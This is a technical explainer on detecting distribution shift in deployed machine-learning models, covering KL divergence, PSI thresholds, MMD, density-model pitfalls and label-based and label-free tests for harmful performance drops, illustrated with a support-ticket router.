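KL(current ‖ reference) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.032 nats

KL(reference ‖ current) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.030 nats

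PSI is their sum, about 0.063. An operator can also calculate it topic by topic, which shows where the change came from:

| Topic | Reference share | Current share | (current − reference) × ln(current / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.022 |
| Technical faults | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Account access | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.041 |
| Total (PSI) | | | 0.063 |

The shares for account access and billing both moved by ten percentage points, but account access contributes almost twice as much because its share was smaller to begin with.

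The entry on KL divergence in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* explains KL(P ‖ Q) as the extra surprise to expect from using Q as a model when the data come from P. KL(current ‖ reference) is therefore the extra surprise to expect from using last year's tickets as a model for this month's. It weights each topic by its current share, so it responds strongly to topics that were rare and are now common. KL(reference ‖ current) responds strongly to topics that were common and have nearly disappeared, for example because a menu option has stopped working.

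The two directions give similar values in this example because the change is small. One becomes infinite, however, when a current topic is absent from the reference. Suppose the company adds "data deletion" to the menu and it takes 5% of tickets, all from billing's share, so the shares go from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) to (0.45, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05). KL(current ‖ reference) contains the term 0.05 ln(0.05/0), which is infinite, and PSI is infinite too. In the other direction, the new topic has a weight of zero, and the divergence is only 0.053 nats. An infinite value is reasonable if the reference shares are exact, because the old process could never have produced such a ticket. But the reference shares usually come from a sample, which may miss a rare topic by chance.

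The common remedy is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small positive number. The divergence then depends heavily on that number. With 0.0001, KL(current ‖ reference) is about 0.26, and with 0.00000001 it is about 0.72. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives code that uses the smaller number to compare an agent's training inputs with its deployment inputs, and reports drift in any feature whose divergence exceeds 0.10. But the code calculates KL(training ‖ deployment), the direction in which new values have almost no weight. The new topic would not trigger an alarm, because its divergence in that direction is only 0.053.

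Another approach is to group rare categories. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the 50 most common categories of each feature and puts the rest into a bin labelled "OTHER". This leaves few empty bins, but it hides changes among the categories within "OTHER".

The same work measures change with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

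JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite because M, the average of P and Q, is zero only where both are zero. It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, and it stays the same if P and Q are swapped. For the "data deletion" example it is about 0.018. However, it gives little extra weight to an entirely new topic. It is also on a different scale from PSI. In the first example it is 0.0078, about one eighth of PSI, so a threshold meant for PSI would be far too high.

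### Where the PSI thresholds come from

Under the usual rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no important change, and operators should investigate a value from 0.1 to 0.25 and act on a higher one. The first example has a PSI of 0.063, so the rule lets the operator ignore it, even though the share of account-access tickets rose by half.

The thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) come from credit scoring. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the name PSI and the thresholds to a 1994 book by Lewis, who used them in an example about credit score distributions. In that example, a PSI above 0.25 meant the bank might have to rebuild its model. Lewis did not derive the thresholds from a statistical test or from the harm a shift would cause. They have since spread well beyond banking, and Alibaba Cloud gives the same thresholds in *population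 stability index*, a documentation page for its general machine-learning platform. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objected that people use the thresholds without knowing how often they cause false alarms or missed shifts.

PSI is almost never exactly zero, because two samples from the same process differ by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, build on a result by Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo. With B bins, n current cases, m reference cases and no real change,

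PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable, the sum of B − 1 squared standard normal values. Its average is B − 1, so the average PSI is about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). The table applies the formula to several window sizes, with the same number of cases in the reference and current windows.

| Bins | Cases in each window | Average PSI with no change | Value that 5% of unchanged windows exceed |
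|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.090 | 0.169 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

With ten bins and 200 cases in each window, about 35% of windows score above 0.1 even when the distribution has not changed. With twenty bins, about 95% do, so the threshold is useless. The topic change in the first example is just large enough to count as unusual with 200 tickets in each window, and it is obvious with 1,000.

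The formula is an approximation, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases in every bin and at least 400 cases in each sample. They also simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the average of a normally distributed feature. With thresholds from the chi-square formula, PSI detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. Jensen-Shannon divergence detected it 27% of the time with 200 cases, but its false alarm rate was 4.3%, compared with 5.6% for PSI.

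Potgieter and colleagues simulated PSI with ten bins and a fixed threshold of 0.25, treating the reference shares as exact. With only 50 current cases and no change in the distribution, PSI exceeded the threshold 24% of the time. With a moderate change, for which the true PSI was 0.1, it exceeded the threshold 55% of the time with 50 cases and 0.03% of the time with 500. A bank that considers such a change harmless would be happy with the second figure, but the fixed threshold makes the decision to rebuild a model depend too much on the number of customers.

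Thresholds from the chi-square formula keep the false-alarm rate fixed, but with large windows they trigger alarms for changes so small that few operators would want one. With 10,000 tickets in each window, a fall in the share of billing tickets from 50% to 48.5%, with an equal rise in account access, is enough to be statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose a test in which the operator first decides how large a change in any bin is tolerable. The test then checks whether the data show a larger change, using a threshold that depends on the sample size and the number of bins.

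If a simulator is available, the operator can choose the threshold for a particular agent. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, trained an agent to control the traffic lights at an intersection in Utah on data from one morning hour. They then varied the number of vehicles and how the vehicles were divided among eight groups of traffic movements. Their distance measure is the largest change in any group's share of the vehicles. Travel time rose by an average of 42% for each increase of 0.02 in this distance, so they suggest taking the agent out of service at 0.04, when travel time has roughly doubled. This threshold applies only to this agent and intersection. A monitor that compares only shares would also miss changes in total volume, and an extra 500 vehicles an hour raised travel time by 76%.

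### Text, images and many features at once

Binning works well for one feature but poorly for many. Twenty features with ten bins each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, so nearly every new input falls into a combination that the reference doesn't contain, and KL(current ‖ reference) is infinite even when nothing has changed. Images have far more features, since even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values. Text has the same problem because customers rarely write exactly the same message twice.

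The simplest solution is to test each feature separately, for example with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With twenty independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Rabanser and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate by the number of tests, so each test here would get 0.25%. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% even if the features depend on each other, but it makes small changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes that affect only the relationship between features.

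In text and images, individual features such as one pixel or the tenth word of a ticket mean little and are hardly worth monitoring. Developers instead use an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from each input, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes embeddings from the image classifier itself and tests windows of them for drift.

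An embedding monitor assumes that the network preserves whatever has changed in the inputs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that the same test can give different results with different embeddings. Rabanser and colleagues note that an embedding maps many inputs to the same point, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves every embedding unchanged. They think such shifts are very unlikely unless someone causes them deliberately. If the embedding comes from the agent's own network, the monitor also depends partly on what the agent has learned, as it would not with a separate network.

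With embeddings in hand, the operator still needs a way to compare two clouds of points. One is to estimate KL divergence from the distances between them. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), in *Divergence Estimation for Multidimensional Densities via k-Nearest-Neighbor Distances*, developed an estimate that in its simplest form is

KL(current ‖ reference) ≈ (d/n) Σ ln(rᵢ / cᵢ) + ln(m / (n − 1))

Here d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of current tickets and m is the number of reference tickets. For current ticket i, cᵢ is the distance to the nearest other current ticket, and rᵢ is the distance to the nearest reference ticket. If current tickets are closer to each other than to the reference tickets, they are in a region with few reference tickets. For example, with two dimensions, 501 current tickets and 500 reference tickets, the last term is zero. If the nearest reference ticket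 is always 1.5 times as far away as the nearest other current ticket, the estimate is 2 ln 1.5, or 0.81 nats.

The method needs no bins, but it assumes that the density of tickets hardly changes over the distance to the nearest neighbour. In many dimensions even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the factor d magnifies any error. With 768 dimensions, a 1% difference in the distances adds 7.6 nats to the estimate. Identical messages are also a problem, because a distance of zero makes the logarithm infinite.

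Kernel density estimation instead replaces each point with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps to get a density for each set. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) used a KL estimate of this kind to decide when to retrain a model. On artificial data, this method retrained the model 15% as often as a daily schedule and gave almost the same average loss, 0.561 against 0.559. On heartbeat recordings, it did much worse than daily retraining because large differences between patients dominated the estimate, making it less sensitive to the changes that mattered for diagnosis.

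An operator can also detect a shift without estimating a divergence, by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Rabanser and colleagues train this classifier on half of the reference and current data and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than guessing. With 100 old and 100 new tickets in the test half, guessing gives about 100 correct answers, and 113 or more would justify an alarm at the 5% level. The classifier can also rank the current tickets by how confidently it labels them as new, so staff can read the clearest examples. The pathology paper mentions a system for diabetic eye screening that used this method to detect changes in image quality, patient demographics and patients' other illnesses.

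The classifier's output can be used to estimate KL divergence. When a calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new tickets gives a ticket a probability c of being new, c/(1 − c) is the ratio of the current density to the reference density at that ticket. The average of ln[c/(1 − c)] over new tickets estimates KL(current ‖ reference). The test itself requires only that the classifier can learn the difference between old and new tickets from the available data, which is difficult in small windows because half the tickets go to training. A good classifier can also find trivial differences, such as a date in the message footer, so the operator has to remove such clues first.

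Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no training. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. Rabanser and colleagues used exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ is the median distance between points in the combined data. The statistic is

MMD² = average k within current + average k within reference − 2 × average k between them

Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 among current tickets, 0.58 among reference tickets and 0.55 between the two sets. MMD² is then 0.62 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.10. To decide whether this is large, the operator pools all the tickets, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The operator raises an alarm if 0.10 is higher than 95% of the values from the random splits.

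*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies MMD to the embeddings of classifiers that screen for unsafe content. With a suitable kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so MMD can respond to a shift that leaves the classifier's scores unchanged. This is the strongest guarantee of any method here, but it holds only with unlimited data. With a finite window, a poorly chosen kernel can rate very different tickets as equally similar. The random divisions are also valid only if the order of the tickets doesn't matter. If one outage produces 200 nearly identical messages in an hour, the order does matter, and false alarms become more common.

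MMD compares whole windows of inputs, so it suits cases in which no single input is suspicious. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who try to copy a language model by sending it many ordinary-looking questions. The useful evidence is a slight difference between a window of questions and normal traffic.

Exact MMD compares every pair of inputs, so doubling the window makes the calculation take about four times as long. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, used a faster approximation on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They inserted artificial drift and compared five tests on the features together with an artificial label, so the results don't reflect inputs alone. For the stronger drift, MMD detected 80.4% of the changed windows and gave false alarms on 3.2% of the unchanged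 ones. It was unreliable when drift affected less than 0.6% of rows. Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests raised an alarm on every window because columns that resembled ID numbers always looked different under the researchers' sampling method. Leaving out such columns easily prevents this failure, but it shows that even a good test needs carefully chosen features.

### Density models and single unfamiliar inputs

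A check that has to wait for a window of tickets runs too late to stop one strange ticket. To judge single inputs, researchers trained density models, which are neural networks that learn how probability is spread over all possible inputs. They planned to flag any input to which the model assigned a low density, or likelihood.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) showed that using a density model's likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. The researchers trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs of the same kind and on photographs of house numbers. The new animal and vehicle photographs scored 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers scored 2.39. A lower score means a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more likely. Other types of density model had the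 same problem, but it did not occur when the researchers trained on house numbers and tested on animals and vehicles. They attribute the problem to the house-number images being smoother, with pixel values that vary less and lie near the centre of the range in the training photographs.

An input can have high density without being typical. For example, the joint density of 3,072 independent standard normal values, as many as in one of these images, is highest when all of them are zero. But in practically every random sample, the squares of the values add up to about 3,072, which makes the log density about 1,536 nats lower than at zero. One would therefore never expect to see a blank, all-zero image, even though it has the highest density.

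In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue that a better model would not solve this, because density depends on how the data are represented, even when two representations contain the same information. Suppose message lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 characters. The density is 2.7 times as high at one character as at 100, so a one-character message looks more normal. If the operator records the logarithm of the length instead, the density is 37 times as high at 100 characters as at one, and the same one-character message looks strange. Both densities are correct, so a novelty score needs some assumption about which differences matter, and the data alone do not supply it.

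This objection doesn't apply to KL divergence, because changing from length to its logarithm multiplies the current and reference densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) uses a ratio to judge single inputs. It trains a second density model on randomly altered inputs, so that the model learns mostly the background, and divides the original model's likelihood by the second model's. For a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089, far worse than guessing, while the ratio reached 0.994. Choosing the alterations requires an assumption about what counts as background.

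*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà et al., 2020) instead corrects the likelihood for how much a standard image format can compress the picture, since simple images tend to get high likelihoods. A typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues, also from 2019, raises an alarm when the average likelihood of a group of inputs is too high or too low. It works best with several inputs at a time, so it loses some of the speed that made density models attractive.

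*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) found that normalizing flows, a family of density models, learn mainly how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most photographs. Training the same models on embeddings instead of pixels improved detection. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood-Based OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining likelihood with an estimate of how many independent ways an input could vary and still be plausible under the model. A simple image can have a high density but few such ways to vary, so the region around it contains very little probability. The method flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the estimate is small.

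## The case for testing whether performance has fallen

An operator monitors the ticket router because misrouted tickets waste staff time and keep customers waiting. Many input changes do neither. If a marketing campaign doubles the number of simple billing questions, an input monitor will raise an alarm, but the router handles those questions well and its error rate falls. Other changes are small but harmful. If a new product accounts for 3% of tickets and the router gets all of them wrong, the error rate rises by almost three percentage points, while the other 97% of tickets look the same.

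The third view is that a monitor should test whether performance has fallen. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that alarms should ignore harmless shifts because each alarm may bring in a human expert or start an expensive retraining. They also think the distinction between covariate shift and class-prior shift is the wrong basis for deciding when to raise an alarm, since either kind can be harmless. For example, a classifier that separates two classes well can keep doing so when one class becomes more common.

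### Why the same shift can raise or lower the error rate

Let p(x) be the old share of inputs of kind x, q(x) the new share, and e(x) the router's error rate on that kind. Under covariate shift the correct answers stay the same, so e(x) doesn't change as long as the router itself doesn't. The overall error rate then changes by

new error − old error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x)

The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the number of times as common an input has become. Its average over the old data is always 1, because Σ p(x) w(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. Writing E for an average over the old data,

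new error − old error = E[w e] − E[w] E[e] = Cov(w, e)

The change in error is therefore the covariance, under the old data, between the density ratio and the local error rate. The error rises if the inputs that have become more common are the ones the router gets wrong more often.

The table applies this to the earlier change in topic shares, with two possible sets of error rates.

| Topic | Old share | New share | Density ratio | Error rate, router A | Error rate, router B |
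|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5% | 30% |
| Technical faults | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Account access | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Overall error before | | | | 11.5% | 19% |
| Overall error after | | | | 14% | 16.5% |

Router A gets worse by 2.5 points and router B gets better by the same amount. The KL divergence of the new topic shares from the old ones is 0.032 nats in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them. For a router with the same error rate on every topic, no change in the shares would affect its overall error rate.

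An operator can use the identity to estimate the new overall error without any new labels. If staff have checked enough old tickets to know the error rate for each topic, they can multiply each rate by the topic's new share and add the results. The estimate is wrong if tickets within a topic have changed, for example because account-access questions are now mostly about a new login system.

In *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training*, Wang and Yang (2026) derive the same identity for robots that learn by imitating an expert. Instead of an error rate, they use the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the robot's, given everything the robot has observed so far. For a fixed robot policy, the average divergence changes between the reference data and deployment by the covariance between the divergence and the density ratio, so it can rise or fall. The covariance form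 requires that every situation in deployment could also have occurred in the reference data, since otherwise the density ratio is infinite. It also doesn't apply when comparing two policies whose actions lead the robot into different situations.

A performance measure that depends on the difficulty of the inputs can move in the wrong direction. In one worked example, the gap between a robot and the expert it imitated grew by 0.042 nats, but the usual score for such robots, the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, improved by 0.065. The score improved because the expert's behaviour was more predictable in the new situations, even though the robot was imitating it less well.

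### How much harm a small divergence allows

KL divergence does put a limit on the change in error, though a loose one. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.1 for the topic shares. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) contains a short proof that an average loss can change by at most this distance times the range of the loss. A ticket is either right or wrong, so the range is 1. Pinsker's inequality, which *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses for a similar purpose, limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Together they give

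|new error − old error| ≤ √(KL/2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats, which most operators would regard as small, allows a change of 10 percentage points. The divergence must be below 0.0002 nats to rule out a change of more than one point. At a PSI of 0.1, the usual threshold for investigating, the smaller of the two KL divergences is at most 0.05 nats, which allows a change of almost 16 points.

Near an error rate of 50%, the limit is almost exact, because a rise from 45% to 55% requires a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. At lower error rates the true limit is tighter, but a divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference still allows an error rate of 5% to rise to almost 10%.

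The guarantee also applies only to the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between the inputs plus the average divergence between the correct answers for each input. A label-free monitor can measure only the input part. It usually underestimates even that, because it compares topic shares, and the divergence between complete tickets is at least as large. A low reading therefore guarantees very little about error.

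### Divergence and damage in practice

Performance can fall sharply even when the measured shift is small. Tonguz and Taschin report in their summary that travel time under the traffic-signal agent in Utah rose by about 50% at a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of 0.02. That distance understated the change in traffic. No group of traffic movements gained or lost more than two percentage points of the traffic, but several groups changed at once, and the absolute changes added up to about 12%. At a distance of 0.12, six times as large, the total was only about twice as high.

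They also tested the agent on real traffic from other hours of the same day. Travel time here includes any delay before a vehicle can set off.

| Hour | Distance from the training hour | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 74 seconds |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 221 seconds |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 315 seconds |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 635 seconds |

The two afternoon hours are almost the same distance from the training hour, but travel time was twice as long in the second. The number of vehicles, which the distance doesn't measure, also differed between hours. When the researchers kept the shares fixed and changed only the total, the agent did worse with either more or fewer vehicles than the roughly 4,000 in its training hour.

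In medical imaging, large changes in the data have sometimes done little measurable harm. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. MMD, applied to image embeddings combined with the outputs of a classifier for 14 conditions, detected the first wave of the pandemic after a delay. The classifier's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks images with a condition above images without it, stayed fairly stable throughout.

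The researchers don't conclude that the alarm was useless. Labels for X-rays can be slow and expensive to get, so an input alarm can help a hospital decide when to pay for them. A hospital that checks performance on a fixed sample of patients also needs to know when the sample no longer resembles the people it treats. Average scores can also hide harm. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

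With 500 images in each set, their input monitor never detected an increase in the share of male patients, even at the largest increase they tried, 50%. With 4,000 images, the increase had to reach 40% before the monitor detected it. A small clinic could take months to collect that many X-rays.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, designed an experiment to separate detectable changes from harmful ones. They used two chest X-ray classifiers. Each turns an image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, which its last layer multiplies by a matrix W to produce 18 outputs. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to the embedding leaves every output the same. The researchers added such changes in three sizes to each classifier. MMD on the embeddings raised an alarm in all six cases, while MMD on the classifier's raw scores for five conditions raised none.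 The embeddings had changed, so the alarms were correct, but the changes could not have affected any diagnosis.

They then altered the images themselves with ten kinds of change, including blur, noise and rotation, each at three strengths. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. To test whether stronger signals meant more harm, the researchers fitted the relationship between signal and harm on nine kinds of change in one classifier and tested it on the tenth kind in the other. They measured harm by the increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The average movement of the output probabilities predicted this increase with a typical error of 0.007. Guessing the average harm from the other nine kinds gave an error of 0.015, and the embedding signals did no better.

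The order changed with other measures of harm. MMD on embeddings best predicted how much AUROC fell, while the movement of the probabilities predicted it less well than the simple guess. Anyone designing a monitor for harm therefore has to specify which kind. The experiment used artificial changes, and both classifiers fell short of the quality the researchers had planned to require. But two better classifiers gave the same result for changes that don't affect the last layer's output. The opposite failure also occurred with these two classifiers when the researchers shifted the outputs by fixed amounts. The embedding monitor missed all six shifts, including four that worsened the Brier score and that the output monitor detected.

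### Testing for a rise in error with labels

If at least some correct answers arrive, even late, an operator can test the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas start by choosing a tolerance, the largest rise in error that the operator is willing to ignore. From a labelled set of old cases they calculate an upper bound on the old error rate. Each time a new label arrives, they update a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when

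lower bound on new error > upper bound on old error + tolerance

The test works for any model and any kind of shift, including concept drift. It controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm by using a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough that all of them are likely to hold at once. Ordinary confidence bounds are designed for a single check. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas calculated one such lower bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It met this target when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

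Suppose staff have checked 1,000 old tickets and found an error rate of 11.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors, adds 3.9 points at the 95% level, giving an upper bound of 15.4%. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the new error rate must exceed 20.4% to show that performance has fallen too far. If the router now gets 25% of tickets wrong, a single check with the same inequality needs about 700 newly labelled tickets to detect the change, and a version that allows repeated checks needs more. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors are much tighter, so a real monitor can use fewer labelled tickets.

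In one experiment, they trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and set a tolerance of ten points. They tested several distortions, including motion blur and zigzag lines drawn over the digits. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs at three strengths, and only the thickest consistently raised an alarm. An input monitor sensitive enough to detect all of these changes would have raised several alarms over harmless ones, without showing that the moved digits were the problem.

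A test that allows the error rate to drift over time tracks the average since deployment, so it reacts slowly to a late change. Suppose the router works normally for 1,000 labelled tickets, with an error rate of 11.5%, and then starts to get 25% wrong. It then takes almost 600 more labelled tickets for the average to pass 16.5%, before any allowance for uncertainty. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm chance of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.05, this guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so the operator has to choose a much smaller δ and accept wider bounds.

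The main drawback of testing performance is the time needed to label tickets. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in router A's error rate from 11.5% to 14% in a single test at the 5% level, staff would need to check about 1,070 tickets, even if they knew the old rate exactly. At five minutes per ticket, this takes 89 hours. The change in topic shares that caused the rise is clear from about 200 unlabelled tickets in each window, though the shares alone don't show whether the change was harmful.

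### Replacing some or all of the labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reduces the number of labels needed by using a second model to check the unlabelled cases, then correcting that model's bias with a few true labels. Suppose a language model classifies 20% of 1,500 tickets as sent to the wrong queue. Staff check another 100 tickets and find that 13% went to the wrong queue, but the language model's figure for the same 100 is 18%. The model overestimates the error rate by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 1,500 tickets is 15%.

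The correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the second model is poor. A good second model reduces the random error, and the method can learn from past data to rely less on a bad one. The limit on false alarms therefore holds without any assumption about calibration.

In the experiments, the combined method raised alarms modestly sooner than labels alone. At each step, the monitor received one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image test, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and labels alone at about step 800, while a method with no labels did not raise one before the experiment ended. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and labels alone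 at about step 530. With GPT-4.1, a much stronger language model, as the checker, the alarm came at step 450 on average. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every method slower.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses no labels after deployment. Its method trains a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors, and uses old labelled data to choose a threshold above which the second model flags a case. For the ticket router, suppose that out of every 100 old tickets, the second model flags 8 that the router got wrong and 2 that it got right. Then 20% of the flags are false, and because the router's total error rate is 11.5%, the flags catch about 70% of its mistakes.

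If the share of flagged tickets later rises to 18%, and false flags still make up no more than 2% of all tickets, at least 16% of tickets must be going to the wrong queue. This is above the old rate of 11.5%, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough tickets to rule out chance. The second model only has to separate most of the bad cases from the good ones, not predict the size of each error.

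The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that false flags do not become more common. A new product could violate this assumption if the second model flagged tickets about the product because they looked difficult, but the router still handled them well. The assumption is weaker than the one behind accuracy estimates based on confidence, but new unlabelled data can't confirm either assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments.

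The experiments used US census data and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model was trained on one state's data from 2014 and run on other states and years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which monitored the average predicted error instead of the share of flagged cases, detected 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false. On artificial shifts in four other datasets, the test detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. An operator could take an alarm from this test seriously, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts in the census data, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that performance has not fallen.

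Another approach uses the alarm to decide when to retrain. In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on the original data, then continue training it on new inputs labelled with the deployed model's most confident predictions. If the classifier learns the new data much less well than the old, their monitor signals that retraining is needed. Their two detectors had F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 for detecting drift in a system that locates devices from radio signals, better than ADWIN and CUSUM. But the drift in these tests came from new classes, such as locations absent from the training data, which the deployed model is bound to get wrong. The results therefore don't show whether the detectors would ignore a harmless shift.

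### Looking for models that disagree

Another label-free approach checks whether the training data determine the answer for a new input. A ticket that reads "you charged me twice in March" resembles many old billing tickets, so any model that handles those correctly will probably send it to billing. The old data constrain the answer much less for a ticket about a speaker that "won't charge". One model could send that ticket to billing and another to technical faults, even though both handle the old tickets equally well. If many new inputs allow this kind of disagreement, the original model's answers to them are less trustworthy.

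Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan turned this idea into a test called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). It trains new versions of the model to agree with the original on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on a window of new inputs. It then does the same with a window of old inputs the model hasn't seen. If the new versions can disagree much more on the new inputs, Detectron raises an alarm. The operator has to keep the training data, which may be impossible if the data are private, and train models during deployment, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

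D3M, the method that Nguyen and colleagues developed for settings such as their hospital model, avoids both. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer gives the model a last layer that produces a distribution over raw scores instead of a single set. Each sample from this distribution acts as a slightly different version of the model.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws a window of old inputs that the model did not train on, compares many sampled versions with the average prediction, and records the highest rate of disagreement. It repeats this for many windows to build a reference distribution.
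3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the highest disagreement rate for a window of new inputs in the same way, and raises an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

For example, if the most divergent version of the router changes the queue for 12 of 50 new tickets, the rate is 24%. If only 10% of old windows reached 20% or more, the monitor raises an alarm.

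The table shows how often D3M and other methods detected three shifts known to reduce performance, using 10 or 50 unlabelled cases. The shifted data were heart-disease data from other hospitals, a newly collected version of a photograph test set, and tissue images from other hospitals. The target false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 / 50 cases | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue images, 10 / 50 |
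|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Classifier that tells old inputs from new | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% / 27% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% |

The photographs are the best evidence for the third view. The people who collected the new set tried to reproduce the old one, so the images look much alike. With 50 images, neither input test's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate. D3M and Detectron detected the change most of the time. But a monitor based on an ensemble of networks detected it 68% of the time with 50 images, so the special kind of disagreement that D3M and Detectron use may not be necessary. On the heart disease data, the ordinary input classifier was the best method with 50 patients.

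D3M's results were also noisy. On the heart disease data, its detection rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 points across runs, and it detected the shift less often with 20 patients than with 10. It needs careful tuning too, because one of its settings can push both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to 100%.

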